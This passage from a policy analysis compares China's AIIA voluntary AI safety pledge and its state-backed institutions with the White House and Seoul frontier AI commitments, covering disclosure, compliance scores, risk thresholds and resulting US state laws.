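The alliance was only one of several bodies involved. CNCERT wrote separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers, and TC260 drafted a guide that covered the agent from installation to removal. Concordia AI does not report which settings the cloud providers changed, or whether fewer users were harmed. The pledge itself may have mattered little, because an association with the same members and contacts could have collected the same practices without a pledge, and the official warnings had already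 given companies a reason to cooperate.

### Safety as compliance

Observers at the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai had mixed impressions of how companies think about safety. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society writes that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat it as a "compliance obligation" rather than a research priority of their own. He found that developers follow the government's rules but already consider them burdensome, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities.

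Several of the people Graylin met blamed American chip controls, arguing that a laboratory short of computing power is more likely to skimp on testing. Chinese companies have an obvious interest in making that argument.

Graylin bases his account on conversations with people he does not name, so it is an informed impression rather than a survey. But it fits the generic disclosures of 2025. It also fits a report in Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based English-language news site, that many companies at the conference seemed more concerned with making AI cheaper to run than with building the most powerful models.

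Paul Triolo, who also attended for the Asia Society, was more encouraged. He saw a maturing network of evaluators and singled out the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which tests models throughout their development and treats safety as an engineering problem. But most of his examples are state-backed institutes, so he and Graylin may both be right. Triolo also found little public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to examine a company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval.

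The pledges can still be useful when companies have a compliance mindset, because a company that expects a promise to become a rule has good reason to prepare early. It will also listen closely to senior officials. In his speech at the conference, Xi referred to "loss of control" (失控), his first known mention of that risk specifically in AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a contributor to DigiChina's forum. Another contributor, Samm Sacks of New America, describes such speeches as guidance that companies interpret and may benefit from following. A company with a compliance mindset might pay more attention to Xi's speech than to a pledge it signed in 2024.

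The disclosures are the one step that clearly followed from the commitments, because CAICT asked signatories for information and 18 supplied it. Changes in how companies build or release models are much harder to trace to the commitments.

Concordia AI reported three such changes in the autumn of 2026: Zhipu's staged release of its GLM-5.3 model in September and, in October, a new safety department at ByteDance and new curbs on cyberattacks in Moonshot's Kimi.

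ByteDance is the strongest case for a link between the pledge and a company's actions, since it had signed and the first commitment calls for a safety team. But ByteDance created the department nearly two years after signing. Zhipu had also signed, but the pledge contains nothing about releasing a model in stages.

Moonshot also acted, although it was not among the 22 signatories. Pressure on companies whether or not they had signed would explain all three steps more easily than the promises would. That autumn, such pressure could have come, for example, from China's AI regulator, which was drawing attention to loss of control and biological risks, or from Beijing's preparations for talks on AI with Washington.

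## Does this differ in kind from Western voluntary commitments?

Western AI companies have made two comparable sets of promises to governments. In July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments). They mainly promised to publish safety frameworks, which explain how each company will handle severe risks from its most advanced models.

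The AIIA's text shares much with both but omits the central idea of the Seoul Commitments. The institutions behind the promises differ more than the texts do.

### Similar wording, and governments on both sides

Singer makes the best case that the AIIA's commitments and the Seoul Commitments are the same kind of promise. Their wording is similar and sometimes identical, and Singer concludes that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. Both cover red-teaming, internal responsibility for safety, and public information about what models can and cannot do, and both promise to use AI on the world's most serious problems.

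Singer sees this as part of a pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an international effort, in the Party's own language, before joining the original. In 2023, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.

Identical English wording is weaker evidence than it seems, because a translator who knew the Seoul text could have borrowed its phrases. Some of the overlap also predates the Seoul text. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists eight "current best practices", which match the eight White House commitments one for one and in the same order. Much of what the AIIA's pledge shares with the Seoul text comes from that list.

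State involvement alone does not distinguish the Chinese pledge from the Western ones, because governments were heavily involved in those too. The UK government announced that it and South Korea had "secured" the Seoul Commitments. Governments also have a continuing role under the commitments, since companies are to take advice from their "home governments" on risk thresholds, where appropriate, and share with them details too sensitive to publish. For Zhipu, the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, that means the Chinese government.

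### What Seoul has and the AIIA's pledge lacks

The Seoul Commitments center on risk thresholds, which are levels of danger that a company sets in advance. Signatories promise to explain how they chose their thresholds, monitor how close a model is to crossing them, and decide beforehand what they will do if it crosses one. They also promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

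*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) describes how companies have put this into practice. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. Its thresholds concern a model's ability to help make weapons of mass destruction and to carry out AI research by itself, and the company must have stronger safeguards in place if a model reaches either one. OpenAI's thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

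The closest equivalent in the AIIA's pledge is its loosely worded "risk baselines", but crossing one does not oblige a company to stop. In other respects the pledge is broader than the Seoul commitments, with more on data and infrastructure security and a specific line on open-source releases. Singer suggests that Beijing may have seen red lines as too restrictive when it wanted AI to boost the economy and did not want to repeat its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

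Chinese institutions have endorsed thresholds elsewhere. AI Frontiers reports that CnAISDA's founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic risks. The Commitments Framework released in CnAISDA's name five months later contains none. Chinese regulators also use numerical thresholds in the national standard for generative AI services, which mainly concerns content, discrimination and reliability. The omission from the Framework therefore looks like a choice about what to ask of companies in this pledge.

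This is the clearest difference between the texts, but it has narrowed in practice. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited a collective action problem, since a company that stops alone may fall behind its rivals. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own. The institute campaigns on extreme risks from AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the index's reviewers share those concerns. But the companies publish these policies, so anyone can check the changes. The policies still include thresholds, though with a weaker promise to stop.

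### Have Western companies kept their promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored all 16 signatories using material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores. The team settled the rest by discussion.

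The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 76.7 percent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3 percent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was about 17 percent. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9 percent, but the company scores it describes average about 17.) The average for watermarking was 92 percent, but many companies earned those points because they did not make audio or image models.

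A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it would score badly. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish such evidence, and the White House did not set up a system to monitor compliance.

The AIIA did better on this point because CAICT at least collected disclosures from most signatories. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest a public report six months after signing, but they want each company to list what it did for each commitment. The AIIA's generic summaries did not include that detail.

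The main Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company has either published a safety framework or it hasn't. Counts of the Chinese signatories differ because the list grew. Zhipu was still the only Chinese signatory when Singer wrote in January 2025. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February, along with Nvidia and the American start-up Magic AI. That made 20 signatories, three of them Chinese, and all three had also signed the AIIA's pledge.

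By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to Zhang and colleagues. None of the three Chinese companies had done so, but neither had five others. The Future of Life Institute's more recent record, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026, covers seven of the signatories:

| Company | Safety framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Meta | Published and substantially implemented |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | Published, implementation in progress |
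| Zhipu (as Z.ai), Mistral | Not published |

The index also grades DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have not signed the Seoul Commitments. In the index's previous edition, the Future of Life Institute had listed Zhipu's framework as published. The newer entry is consistent with Zhang and colleagues, and with AI Frontiers, which found in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled its Seoul commitments.

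However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low scores. It found many commitments so vague that an outsider could not predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. The AIIA's "realistic" baselines have the same weakness.

Nobody appears to have scored the AIIA's signatories on each promise. The closest figure comes from a Concordia AI survey, cited by Zhang and colleagues, in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. The survey did not measure compliance with the pledge, which does not clearly require companies to publish test results.

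### Does the ministry's role change what a promise is?

The argument that the Chinese pledge differs in kind rests on CAICT's roles in drafting, disclosure, testing and standards. A company that refuses to sign will probably have to deal with the institute again when it wants a product tested or wants to influence a standard. Refusing could therefore hurt the company even if nobody makes a threat. Singer argues more mildly that the ministry's backing gives the promises extra weight, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow the government's priorities.

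This arrangement closely resembles what political scientists call state corporatism, in which the state creates or licenses a small number of associations and gives each one a monopoly on representing its sector. In return, the state controls their choice of leaders and the demands they make. Scholars developed the idea in the 1970s, largely to explain authoritarian governments in Latin America.

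Unger and Chan's *State corporatism and business associations in China* (2015) contrasts state corporatism with "societal corporatism", in which an association's members have more influence over it. Business associations in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan moved in that direction as those countries became more democratic. The study, which includes case studies of China's two major business associations, found that the Chinese state still dominated and would probably continue to do so for decades. An essay in American Affairs also describes China's approach as top-down, but describes a "snail's-pace" effort to move towards a bottom-up one.

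The AIIA fits this model in some ways. The state sponsors it and is heavily represented among its leaders, and members receive benefits. But companies do not have to join, and the alliance has no monopoly, since the CAC has its own association.

Research on Latin America also found that corporatism constrained businesses less than it constrained trade unions, because businesses often had informal influence within the state. China's largest AI companies may have similar influence. Singer notes that Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on the government's draft annual work report. A company with such access does not need an industry alliance to make its views known.

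Another idea from political science, the "shadow of hierarchy", requires much less state control. An industry regulates itself because it expects the government to legislate if it doesn't, so the threat of legislation has to be credible. Heritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, applied the idea to industry in Europe, where politicians relied on companies' expertise in technically complex areas.

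The White House commitments fit this description well. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended their commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The Chinese case fits less well. Companies there already face binding rules, and a state institute led the work on the pledge, so they are hardly writing their own rules to prevent state regulation.

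Companies might still sign to stay on good terms with officials, but the CAC has more immediate power over them because it can refuse to approve a chatbot. The argument that refusing to sign would hurt a company would be stronger if the CAC considered the pledge when approving services, and there is no public evidence that it does.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also concluded that the ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected Chinese regulation, with little safety leadership by the companies themselves.

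### Five points compared

| | AIIA commitments | White House and Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts? | CAICT leads; the companies' share of the drafting is unclear | Governments broker the texts; the companies' share of the drafting is unclear |
| Can a company decline? | Some have not signed; the cost is unknown | Yes, and some have not signed |
| Who sees the disclosures? | CAICT asks for details; the public gets short summaries | The public sees what companies choose to publish; some share more with governments |
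| What follows a breach? | No stated penalty and no known case | No stated penalty; outside researchers publish the failures |
| Do promises become law? | Some overlap with later rules; most of the additions are not yet law | Safety frameworks are a legal duty in California, and will be in New York from 2027 |

Little is known about what happens to a Chinese company that declines to sign. Moonshot had not signed by July 2025, and there is no public report that it was punished. This is weak evidence that companies can refuse freely, because Moonshot may never have been asked, and a lost subsidy or a slower approval would leave little public trace. Most Chinese companies also stayed out of the Seoul Commitments, even though the organisers had approached some of them before the summit.

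In the West, xAI is not among the 16 signatories of the White House commitments, and Meta declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show compliance with the EU's AI Act another way. They can therefore learn the consequences of declining from the law, whereas companies in China would have to guess.

There is also little information on breaches. The AIIA's text makes signatories "subject to the oversight of all stakeholders" but, unlike the internet industry's 2002 pledge, has no complaints procedure. The Seoul commitments carry no formal penalty either, and the eight companies without a framework have mainly faced bad publicity. An AIIA signatory would be harder to embarrass this way, because its commitments are worded so loosely that an outsider could rarely prove a breach.

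Western disclosure is not always public either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, is probably the closest Western counterpart to the AIIA. Its members agreed to tell one another about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their models. According to the Future of Life Institute, the forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but not which companies had shared what. The main difference is that forum members share this information with rival companies, while the AIIA's signatories report to a ministry's institute.

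The forum's six members averaged 74 percent on the White House commitments, compared with 41 percent for the other ten signatories. The difference may not be due to membership, since the members are also some of the largest AI developers.

### From pledge to law in the United States

Singer argues that AIIA pledges foreshadow regulation, and the link between promises and law is at least as clear in the United States. The White House text described its commitments as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime", and two US states have since made the main promise of the Seoul commitments a legal duty.

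California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and what precautions it will take when a model crosses a threshold. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent risk. Fines can reach $1 million.

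New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly identical text and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the normal reporting deadline to 72 hours and raises the maximum fine for repeat violations to $3 million.

Zhang and colleagues write that companies' voluntary frameworks informed both laws and the EU's code of practice. This link is easier to trace than the one Singer draws from the AIIA's 2019 pledge to China's rules on algorithms and deepfakes. The main promise companies made in Seoul was to publish a safety framework, and California required this 16 months later.

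China and the United States differ in who turns the promise into law. The British and South Korean governments brokered the Seoul Commitments, and American state legislatures, which had no part in them, wrote the laws. In China, CAICT is involved in both stages, so a company that objects to a pledge may be arguing with the people who will later decide the technical details of its legal duties.

The American laws also leave much to the companies. SB 53 requires a developer to follow a framework that the developer itself writes. The law had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

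Zhang and colleagues want China to require frameworks of this kind too. They argue that risk thresholds would fit the prevention and early-warning stages of the country's existing system for handling emergencies. If regulators took this advice, Chinese law would include the main idea of the Seoul Commitments, which the AIIA's pledge left out.
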